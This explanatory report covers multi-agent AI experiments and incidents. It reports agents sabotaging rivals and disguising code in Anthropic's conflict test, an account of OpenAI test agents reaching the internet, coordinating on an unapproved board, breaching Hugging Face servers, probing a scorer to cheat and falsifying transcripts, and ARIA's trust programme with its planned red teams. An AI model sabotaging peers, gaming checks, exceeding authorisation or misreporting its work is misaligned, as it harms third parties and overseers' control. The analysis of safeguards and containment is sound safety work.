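The groups that Kim and colleagues tested all worked towards a single goal. In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous behaviour, published an experiment in which three agents had tasks that could not all succeed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that every model tested began to sabotage its rivals. Claude Mythos 5 still ended 98% of its runs in a truce.

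### How the conflict escalated

In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. The program ran on a fourth machine, where the agents had administrator rights. The researchers did not tell the agents about one another and watched each run for four hours.

The agents soon noticed that something was interfering with their work and quickly assumed it was deliberate. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised code to look harmless or like another agent's. Each defence looked like an attack to the other two agents. For example, if the Rust agent shut down a competing program to protect its own, the Go agent saw its work stop for no apparent reason and had grounds to retaliate.

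Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, and by *passivity* if all but one gave up. It ended in a *truce* if all three agreed on a solution, such as standing down. The remaining runs never reached a settlement. One detail in the table, Sonnet 5's rank, comes from a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*.

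| Model | How its runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or without a settlement |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Sonnet 5 | Second-highest share of truces |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by force and then a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first won by force |

In many of the truces, agents apologised in notes to each other, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. The 98% figure is based only on how the runs ended. In some of them, one Mythos 5 agent had locked out the others before it reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

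*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, reasonably calls the setup closer to a stress test, and these figures do not show how often agents would conflict in a real company. The researchers created the conflict, gave all three agents the power to lock each other out, and left them to discover each other through the damage. A company's agents would often have a task list or a message channel that revealed the overlap earlier. All the models also came from one developer. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but it doesn't describe the case.

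### Tournaments that favour whoever proposes them

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents invented a tournament to settle the conflict. Each agent wrote its own version of the program, the agents compared the versions' performance, and the winner took over the live system.

In one run, the Rust agent proposed such a contest. It reasoned that the agents should agree on an objective measure everyone could verify, and that Rust would probably win. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", meaning choosing a measure for the result it would give. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the contest, lost and gave up their tasks.

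A measure can be accurate and still decide the contest in advance. Suppose the three versions had these results:

| Measure | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 2 milliseconds | 3 milliseconds | 9 milliseconds |
| Time to build a new version | 240 seconds | 15 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Company programmers who know the language | 2 | 5 | 14 |

Rust wins on the first measure, Go on the second and TypeScript on the third. All three measures are easy to verify, and a company could reasonably care about any of them, so whoever chooses the measure decides which language wins. Combining the measures into one score does not solve the problem, because the agents would then have to choose the weights.

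The agents could each propose a measure and pick one at random. That would be fair to the agents, but here it would amount to picking the language at random. The principals should choose the measure, ideally before any agent starts work, because only they know why they wanted the program rewritten.

### Whether a truce serves the principals

Only one version of the program can be live, so at least two principals would have been disappointed whatever the outcome. A truce at least stops the sabotage. If the agents also explain the problem and ask a person to decide, the principals lose some time but keep control of the decision.

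If the agents settle the conflict with a tournament, their principals don't get to decide which task to abandon. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that delegation failed for this reason, even though the agents reached an agreement. Suppose migrating to Rust is worth £5,000 to its principal, migrating to Go £12,000 and migrating to TypeScript £4,000. If the agents hold a speed contest and Rust wins, the company gets £7,000 less than it would have from Go, though all three agents would report that they had resolved the conflict fairly.

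Training agents to yield more readily would produce more truces, but it could also make them abandon their principals when they should not. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents which readily defer to a group's goals are more likely to collude on a large scale. Agents that hold firmly to their own tasks are harder to recruit into collusion but more likely to fight.

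Agreement between agents can also harm other people, as with the price cartels among the simulated vending machines. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each paid the same amount for it. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

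### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they have similar instructions and information. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate code branches the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Although they could have compared plans, agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

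Similar choices do the most harm when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a few at once. Without any other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for access 30 times a second. Asking more often helps an agent only if the others don't do the same. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

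The three agents on the server were copies, so if one mistook interference for sabotage, the other two probably did too. A more patient agent might have stopped to ask what was happening.

Shared mistakes weaken a group of agents just as they weaken a pair of evaluators. If three agents each misread a situation 10% of the time, all three misread it together in 0.1% of cases when their mistakes are independent and in 10% when they always act alike. If these two possibilities are equally likely, the figure is about 5%, which is about 50 times the rate for independent agents.

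For the same reason, Anderson recommends that monitors use different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family. When agents compete for a crowded resource, random delays can help because one agent will usually retry before the others. If they all wait exactly five minutes, they collide again.

### Searching together and building together

Agents work together more easily when their tasks do not depend on each other. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was new and real. For comparison, the researchers ran independent agents, each assigned a particular part of the code to search.

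With Mythos Preview, the coordinated team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The team used 27 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so the team found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3.2. But roughly half of the team's flaws were outside the areas where the independent agents had to look. Without these, the team's rate falls to about 5, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

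The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. With Opus 4.8, the team found 41 flaws and the independent agents found 14, with three in common, according to the LessWrong summary. A developer with enough money might therefore use both methods.

The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a more even comparison, in which a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team with the same computing power. The study covered only reasoning about text, where splitting up the work may help less than it does in a search through 15 software projects.

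Building one product together was much harder. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a fantasy game, and none of the games was good. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals to change the shared code and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few became part of the game because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their proposals accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents were the only ones that often edited each other's files and still got most of their changes accepted.

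Having agents avoid each other works only if the job can be divided. Anthropic engineers saw this when parallel copies of Claude tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

*CooperBench* (2026) tests pairs of agents on programming tasks that affect each other and compares them with one agent doing both tasks. According to its documentation, pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent. The pairs spent up to 20% of their budget on messages, which reduced conflicts between their changes but not the number of failures. Both models are now about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

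### Locks, ownership and compulsory reading

The simplest way to settle a conflict is a *lock*, which gives one agent the sole right to change something until it finishes. The server only has to record which agent holds the lock, but it must be able to block changes by the others. The server in Anthropic's experiment could not block them because all the agents had administrator rights. Locks usually need a time limit, since an agent that crashes while holding one would otherwise block the rest forever.

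A lock would have prevented the three agents from changing the live program at the same time, but not from undoing each other's work. Once the Rust agent had finished and released the lock, the Go agent could have taken it and replaced the Rust version. The TypeScript agent could then have replaced the Go version.

*Ownership* lasts longer than a lock. The company could give each agent its own copy of the program, so that all three could complete their versions without interfering with each other. The company doesn't need to know how much each task is worth to do this, but someone still has to decide which version goes live. Making separate versions also triples the work, and the company may throw two-thirds of it away.

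Software can also make agents read their messages before they act. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each represented a different person in a group order or booking. One person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and another person's agent usually placed the order. The ordering agent had been sent the request in 94–99% of cases, but the request had entered its context before it ordered in only 47–67%.

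The researchers reran failed orders, in some cases blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns with the block and 45.5% of those without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. A similar block on Anthropic's server could have made the agents read about each other's tasks before they replaced the live program. It would have needed a shared message channel, and it would only have revealed the conflict, so the agents would still have had to settle it.

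### A fixed order of priority

A company can also decide in advance which tasks or principals come first. If the Go migration ranks highest, the other two agents stand down as soon as they learn of it. The agents need to know both the ranking and which other tasks are active. If the Rust agent doesn't know about the other tasks, it might assume that its own is the only one and carry on. The ranking must also be stored where the agents cannot edit it, or one of them could promote itself.

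Paliskara and colleagues found that clear priorities can help a great deal. In one test, four agents each had to fix a piece of code and get it into a software release, but there was not enough time for all four. In another, agents for urgent patients had to find appointments in a full clinic calendar by moving routine ones. The researchers compared a single agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent.

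| Task and model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents | Separate agents with clearer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software release, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Software release, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 97% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% | 91.8% |

The release figures are shares of the highest value the agents could have achieved. The clinic figures show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. For the release, the clearer rules were the manager's order of priority and an early announcement of which change to drop. These teams also had a leader, but Opus 5 agents did about as well without one once they knew the order of priority. In the clinic, the rules told agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the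 call.

The single agent ran without these extra rules, so the table does not show that separate agents do better than a single agent with the same instructions. The results for the release with clearer rules also come from only five runs of each scenario.

A fixed order fails when circumstances change. The Go migration may rank first in January and be almost worthless by June, and an agent that follows the old ranking will still put it first. Tasks at the bottom may never get done. Agents also need another way to choose between two tasks with the same rank.

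### A central arbiter

A central arbiter can take changing circumstances into account. If one agent had received all three migration requests, it would probably have noticed the conflict immediately. But to choose well among them, it would need to know each principal's reasons, deadline and authority.

Anthropic's tests of shared information show why it helps to have all the facts in one place. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. For example, all four agents might know three points in favour of candidate A and one in favour of candidate B, while each also knows a different extra point for B. Each agent then sees three points for A and two for B, but together they know five for B. In 400 tests per model, Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups using the other models and 50% for random choice. A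 single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

Paliskara and colleagues found a similar advantage when agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget. One Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the highest possible value, compared with 30% for separate agents. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. In the larger teams, most agents did nothing. Adding a leader improved the results at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. With four or eight researchers, a leader told to rank jobs by value did better than the single agent.

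An arbiter may still choose badly between principals. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that most systems assume a single dominant user. On *Muses-Bench*, a test of agents that serve several people with different aims and levels of authority, the best model averaged 85.6%, and no model scored above 64.8% on arranging meetings.

False reports can also mislead an arbiter. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In the server conflict, each agent might exaggerate the urgency of its own migration.

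An arbiter also needs the power to enforce its decision. In some versions of the game experiment, the prompt made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes this to the role existing only as text, with no power to cancel work or control budgets. An arbiter on the shared server would need to be the only agent with permission to replace the live program, although an attacker who took over that agent would control the whole system.

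### Bidding by worth or asking a person

Agents can also bid for the right to change the program, as they do for tasks in a second-price auction. With the values in the earlier example, the Go agent would win with a bid of £12,000 and pay £5,000. The company would get the most valuable migration without an arbiter having to understand all three.

Bidding works only if the principals have told their agents what each migration is worth. Otherwise the agents have to guess, and copies of one model may guess similar amounts. If bids cost nothing, agents have a reason to exaggerate. If departments pay from their own budgets, a rich department can outbid a poorer one whose task would help the company more. The bids also leave out the harm to customers if the program stops working during the change.

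Escalating to a person is the best choice when the principals' own instructions conflict, as they did here. However skilled an agent is, it can't work out for itself whether the company prefers Rust or Go. The agents have to recognise the conflict and find someone with authority over all three tasks. If they ask only the principal who wanted Rust, they will probably get a biased answer. A biased question can have the same effect, for example if the Rust agent's message mentions only response times.

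People are also much slower than agents. If agents report 50 conflicts a day and each takes a manager ten minutes to understand, the manager has more than eight hours of extra work a day. Many managers would start approving whatever the agents suggested. It makes sense to settle routine conflicts by priority or locks and to escalate only those that would cancel someone's task or cause damage that is hard to reverse.

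The decision to stop should not depend entirely on the agents, since some Mythos agents locked out their rivals before reconsidering. Ordinary software could freeze the live program when, for example, two agents have each replaced the other's version twice. It could then notify a person. Until that person decides, the server can keep running the original Python version, which leaves all three migrations possible.

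## Unplanned coordination in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Anthropic put its three agents on one server, so they were bound to meet. OpenAI tried to keep its agents apart, but in July 2026 many of them found one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety.

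### From a note in May to an attack in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to use a specific weakness in a program to obtain a piece of data called a *flag*. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

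The behaviour began two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new research models. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its accompanying technical report, and the outside investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training has a task it cannot do without the internet. It tries to get online and fails |
| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file |
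| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, partly with the help of such notes. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they advise that the test can continue |
| 4–7 July | The service breaks down. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the board, and restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board |
| 10 July | An agent shares access to Hugging Face accounts |
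| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at the same time, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to connect its agents with the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July breakdown did not understand the board's significance, although other staff had already seen agents using it.

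### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit it, because they had read that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

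Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. They used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both an answer and how the scorer had treated it.

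The agents were instructed to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other method would fail. Unlike the firms in the simulated market, which could obey the rules and still make a profit, an agent with an impossible task would fail if it obeyed, so it had nothing to lose by getting caught cheating. The warning led many agents to look for ways to deceive the scorer.

### How they found partners and divided the work

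The agents had no directory or formal profiles. They put task numbers in their names and messages, which let agents with the same task find each other. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agent that started the board later handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The new agent became a leading coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others, as contractors do in the Contract Net. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled had received work that started with this coordinator.

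Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own task. They looked for agents that had little budget left, or that seemed to have no chance of passing because they had already seen their flag. This was a sensible way to allocate the work, because these agents had the least to lose. Recruiters also pressured volunteers. When one volunteer tried to delay for two hours, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds".

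The agents also made rules for shared files, with named owners and messages such as HOLD and VETO. When one owner stopped responding and its file disappeared, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner thanked the teammate when it returned. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a riskier plan, and some agents ignored requests to pause.

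Agents began signing important messages on 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature did not show that the sender had any right to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot watch the scorer run. Through the board, one agent could risk its own task to collect information about the scorer for the others. After several failures, a volunteer, with help from at least half a dozen agents, revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

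The board also spread discoveries quickly. On 11 July, one agent found a new way to obtain data from Hugging Face and another posted instructions for repeating it. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The board also kept discoveries available after the agents that made them had stopped running.

Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. They say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the study period. Agents spread false theories about when their computers would restart, and some crashed their own runs while testing ideas.

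Coordination between agents improved results per token only slightly in Anthropic's search for software flaws, but Anderson argues that it helps more in real attacks, because agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond.

### When a message looks like permission

One agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that its instructions did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. A different agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

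In the Contract Net, a manager can authorise a contractor to do a task only if the manager has the right to assign it. No agent on the board had the right to attack Hugging Face, so none could authorise another to do it. OpenAI had trained its models to delegate work through an official tool, and it believes this training led to the unauthorised communication.

It is less clear how much the messages changed what agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used this board. Anderson points out that those that did probably found it because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have justified what they were inclined to do anyway. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning the investigators classified, 25 mentioned an assignment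 or division of labour and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Peers may also have influenced agents that did not mention them.

Dividing the attack among 700 agents made many of their contributions small. Some agents gained access, while others wrote tools or passed on messages. OpenAI was the principal of all the agents and had set up the test, so responsibility did not depend on which agent did what.

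Responsibility would be harder to assign if the agents had different principals. Suppose the cleaning firm's agent in the office move posts a door code, the network installer's agent finds the personnel files and the removal firm's agent copies them. Each firm could say that its agent did only part of the work. The investigators could trace almost all the messages on OpenAI's board to particular agents because one company held the records. Separate firms would have to agree in advance to keep compatible records and share them after an incident.

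### What the records show about objections

Not every agent went along with the group. One saw that others were uploading malicious data and decided to avoid them. Another asked for permission to email a dataset's owner through a system the agents had broken into. A third vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the second agent obeyed.

OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. This qualifies Anderson's remark that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the swarm.

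These objections reached other agents, but Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human and only three to six that considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to report, though none looked for one. The finding does not show what the agents would have done if they had had an obvious reporting channel.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models in the attack, so it may have been a poor judge of its own copies.

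The agents had also falsified parts of the record. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent appears to run one command but actually ran another or received a false result. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. A trace is therefore weaker evidence of completed work if the agent can alter it.

The outside investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so the training explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine such causes after an incident, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour.

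### A group failure or a training failure

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that many copies of a model can become dangerous in the same situation even if the model has no lasting harmful goal. Evidence that a model lacks such a goal would therefore not rule out a sudden failure by a large group. He also notes that the test reports companies publish with new models contain very few tests of groups.

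His most speculative claim is that rogue groups will tend towards ambitious goals, because agents with such goals are more likely to get stuck and seek help, and because attempts to remove rogue groups will leave the most persistent ones. He admits that the evidence is mixed. The agents kept to the modest goal of passing their test, but he sees persistence in how they rebuilt the board after OpenAI wiped it. However, OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed, so new agents may have repeated what the model had learned.

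The breach can also be read as mainly a failure of containment and training that could have happened with a single agent. The agent tried to get online on 8 May, four days before the first note on the board. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that this behaviour had become more common in a run that contributed to the research model. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the warnings the company missed and the gaps in its monitoring.

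This reading explains well why agents were willing to break the rules, but not how far they got. The agent working alone on 8 May failed, and the agents that succeeded on 26 May relied partly on shared information. A better test would be to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a message board, then compare how often agents broke the rules and what they achieved.

### What OpenAI changed

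In August, OpenAI announced stronger isolation for its test environments and tighter limits on internet access. It now requires automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning during all training and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

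OpenAI's own tests suggest that some of these safeguards could have made a large difference. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness from its public products reduced attempts to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. However, OpenAI had already improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the monitoring may work less well on a kind of misbehaviour the company has not seen.

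OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It plans to reward agents for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is impossible, which would give them an alternative to cheating. Other training will teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. To do so, an agent needs to reliably check who authorised an instruction, and neither the names nor the signatures on the message board made that possible.

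## ARIA's Scaling Trust programme to build and test the parts together

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting nearly £50 million into tools that would let agents with different owners check each other's claims and hold each other to agreements. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), uses *contract* broadly to include security protocols as well as legal agreements.

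ARIA expects agents to make contracts worthwhile where they now cost too much. In an example it took from Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents a small fee to use their street. At present, nobody would draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution, so a council either closes the street to vehicles or lets them pollute it.

The programme funds open-source tools, basic research and a testing ground called the Arena. The Arena has not opened yet, so most of this section describes plans.

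### One loan application in four steps

ARIA divides an agent's work into four components, though it accepts that developers may merge some of them.

| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gathering | What the user wants, in vague terms | A security policy |
| Negotiation | Each party's security policy | One shared policy |
| Security reasoner | The agreed policy | A protocol that the agents can run |
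| Report | The record of what happened | A short, convincing statement for the user |

One of ARIA's examples is *verifiable forgetting*, in which a person shares their financial history with a lender and can confirm after the decision that the lender no longer has it. Suppose Dana applies for a loan and tells her agent that the lender mustn't keep her bank records.

Her agent first has to turn this into a policy. The policy might allow the lender to use twelve months of transactions for one decision and require it to delete them the same day. But Dana hasn't said whether the lender may keep the credit score it calculates from the transactions, or what should happen if she appeals. ARIA wants agents to find such gaps while asking as few questions as possible. All the later steps rely on the policy, so if it is wrong, they may work perfectly and still protect the wrong thing.

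The lender's agent has its own policy, which requires it to keep the reasons for each decision in case of a complaint. The two agents could agree that the lender keeps the decision and its three main reasons but not the transactions. ARIA also wants safeguards for this negotiation, because the lender's agent might persuade or trick Dana's agent into dropping its demand for deletion. ARIA has not settled whether agents can negotiate safely in ordinary language or need a restricted one.

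The security reasoner then designs the protocol. It can begin with an ideal version, in which a completely trustworthy person reads the records, applies the lender's formula, announces the result and forgets everything else. Next, it looks for technology that can replace this person, then writes the code. In one possible solution, Dana's agent encrypts the records so that only a sealed area of the lender's processor can read them. The lender's program runs inside that area, releases the decision and reasons, and erases the key, so nobody can open the encrypted file that the lender still has.

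ARIA describes four levels of skill for this component. An assistant advises a person, an orchestrator combines tools that experts have approved, an engineer designs complex protocols, and a researcher discovers new cryptographic methods. Dana's case probably needs only an orchestrator because the parts already exist. An orchestrator is also easier to trust, since experts can examine the parts in advance.

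Finally, Dana's agent reports that the agreed program ran once, released only the decision and three reasons, and erased the key at 14:05. The agent should attach evidence that Dana or another program can check. ARIA told applicants in its question-and-answer sheet for *Scaling Trust* (2026) that it had not yet defined a format for the underlying record.

### What proofs and secure hardware can show

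The sealed area in Dana's example is *secure hardware*. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program loaded into the area and signs it with a built-in secret key. Dana's agent compares this fingerprint with that of the program both sides approved. Dana has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust that nobody has extracted the key or found a way to spy on the sealed area.

A *cryptographic proof* removes the need to trust the chip. Dana's own computer could run the lender's formula and send the result with a proof that it followed every step. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the lender learns nothing about her records beyond the result, and it has nothing to delete because it never receives them. But Dana's computer needs the formula, which the lender may want to keep secret. Other methods can calculate on data that stays encrypted, but they require more computation.

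Many such proofs turn the calculation into polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*² + 3*x* + 1. If Dana's computer does any step incorrectly, its polynomial differs from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree one million can have the same value at no more than a million points. If the proof tests one point chosen at random from about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, a false calculation has less than a one in two trillion chance of passing. The lender can check the proof much faster than it could repeat a long calculation.

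Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. ARIA acknowledges that this kind of cryptography is still impractical for many applications, whereas secure hardware is already practical but gives weaker guarantees. ARIA suggests using hardware when little is at stake, and cryptography when the stakes are higher and users can accept the overhead.

Neither method shows that the data is true. Dana could invent a salary and prove that the lender's formula approves it. To prevent this, the bank can sign the records and the proof can include a check of the bank's signature, but the lender still has to trust the bank.

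A proof of deletion also cannot establish that every copy of ordinary data is gone, because people can copy such data without leaving a trace. Erasing the key protects Dana only because the records were never readable outside the sealed area. If she had emailed her bank statements to the lender the week before, no report could prove that every copy was gone.

A proof of how work was done does not establish that the work is good. It can show that the lender used the agreed formula even if the formula is unfair. It could also show that a particular language model judged a report acceptable, but such models sometimes accept worthless answers.

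Evidence about the physical world is even weaker. In the office move, the network installer's agent could prove that its test program received sixty replies, but one computer in the installer's van might have sent them all. ARIA therefore funds research on physical evidence, such as tamper-resistant sensors and *physically unclonable functions*, which use tiny manufacturing irregularities to identify an object. A sealed tracker identified this way could show that it had reached the new office, but not that the server cabinet was still attached to it or that the servers worked.

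### Agents that write and enforce their own contracts

Before the main programme began, ARIA funded 14 short projects between December 2025 and February 2026. In one, Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa studied whether agents that do not trust each other can design the rules of their own cooperation. Two agents negotiated a contract and wrote it as a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain, where no single party controls the records. In ARIA's interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro says that the agents produced useful contracts and could enforce them, and that agents can negotiate in seconds what might take people months.

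In the interview, Marro gives no success rates and does not describe the models or the contracts they wrote. His results therefore support the claim that agents can do this, but not that they do it reliably or get better terms than people would.

He also describes the resulting enforcement as impossible to undermine, which is true only within limits. In the earlier example of the removal firm that could withdraw for £600, both sides could pay deposits into a smart contract, which would transfer the penalty automatically if the firm withdrew, so neither side could refuse to pay. But the contract cannot check for itself whether a van arrived on Saturday. It relies on a report from a person or device, which may be wrong. It can also take only the money that the parties have deposited, and it would enforce any mistakes the agents made in its code.

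A separate study, *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), tests self-interested agents with a bargaining task called CT-Bench. Their contracts range from ordinary language to formal terms. Across a range of models, agents did poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions. This matters for Marro's approach because a customer and a large supplier are rarely in equal positions.

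Marro wants to move from two agents to 10, 100 or 1,000, and from contracts to complete rules for an organisation. This would be much harder to check, because ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500, and a contract that suits one pair may harm the others.

### How the Arena will test agents

The Arena will be a physical site in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. According to the programme page for ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA is building it with BT6, Amodo Design and Andon Labs, which created the vending-machine simulation. ARIA first planned to launch a digital version in October 2026, but the Arena is now due to open in early 2027.

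Some teams will try to run successful organisations. Others will be *red teams*, which earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. Under the rules proposed in ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), a red team's only goal is to make another agent break its security policy, and ARIA will enter its own agent and red team as a baseline. Live attackers are useful because, unlike a fixed set of test questions, they can adapt to a defence.

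In one proposed challenge, agents score points for finding the overlap between their private data but lose points if anyone learns more than that. For example, two firms might look for customers they share without revealing the rest of their customer lists. A known cryptographic method solves this problem, but the instructions would not mention it, so the challenge also tests whether agents realise they need it. In another challenge, robot teams map a disaster site and sort the injured by urgency while some agents share false information.

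In its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), ARIA plans an initial prize pool of £8 million. It would divide £250,000 a quarter among the active challenges and award £1 million for each season's grand prize. Winners must open-source their agents before collecting the money.

ARIA proposes to score each agent separately for *utility*, its ability to complete tasks, and *security*, its ability to respect its policy. The scores in this table are invented. Utility is the percentage of tasks completed, and security is the percentage of sessions in which the agent kept to its policy.

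| Agent | Utility | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 | 98 | 84 |
| Fast | 100 | 72 | 86 |
| Silent | 0 | 100 | 50 |

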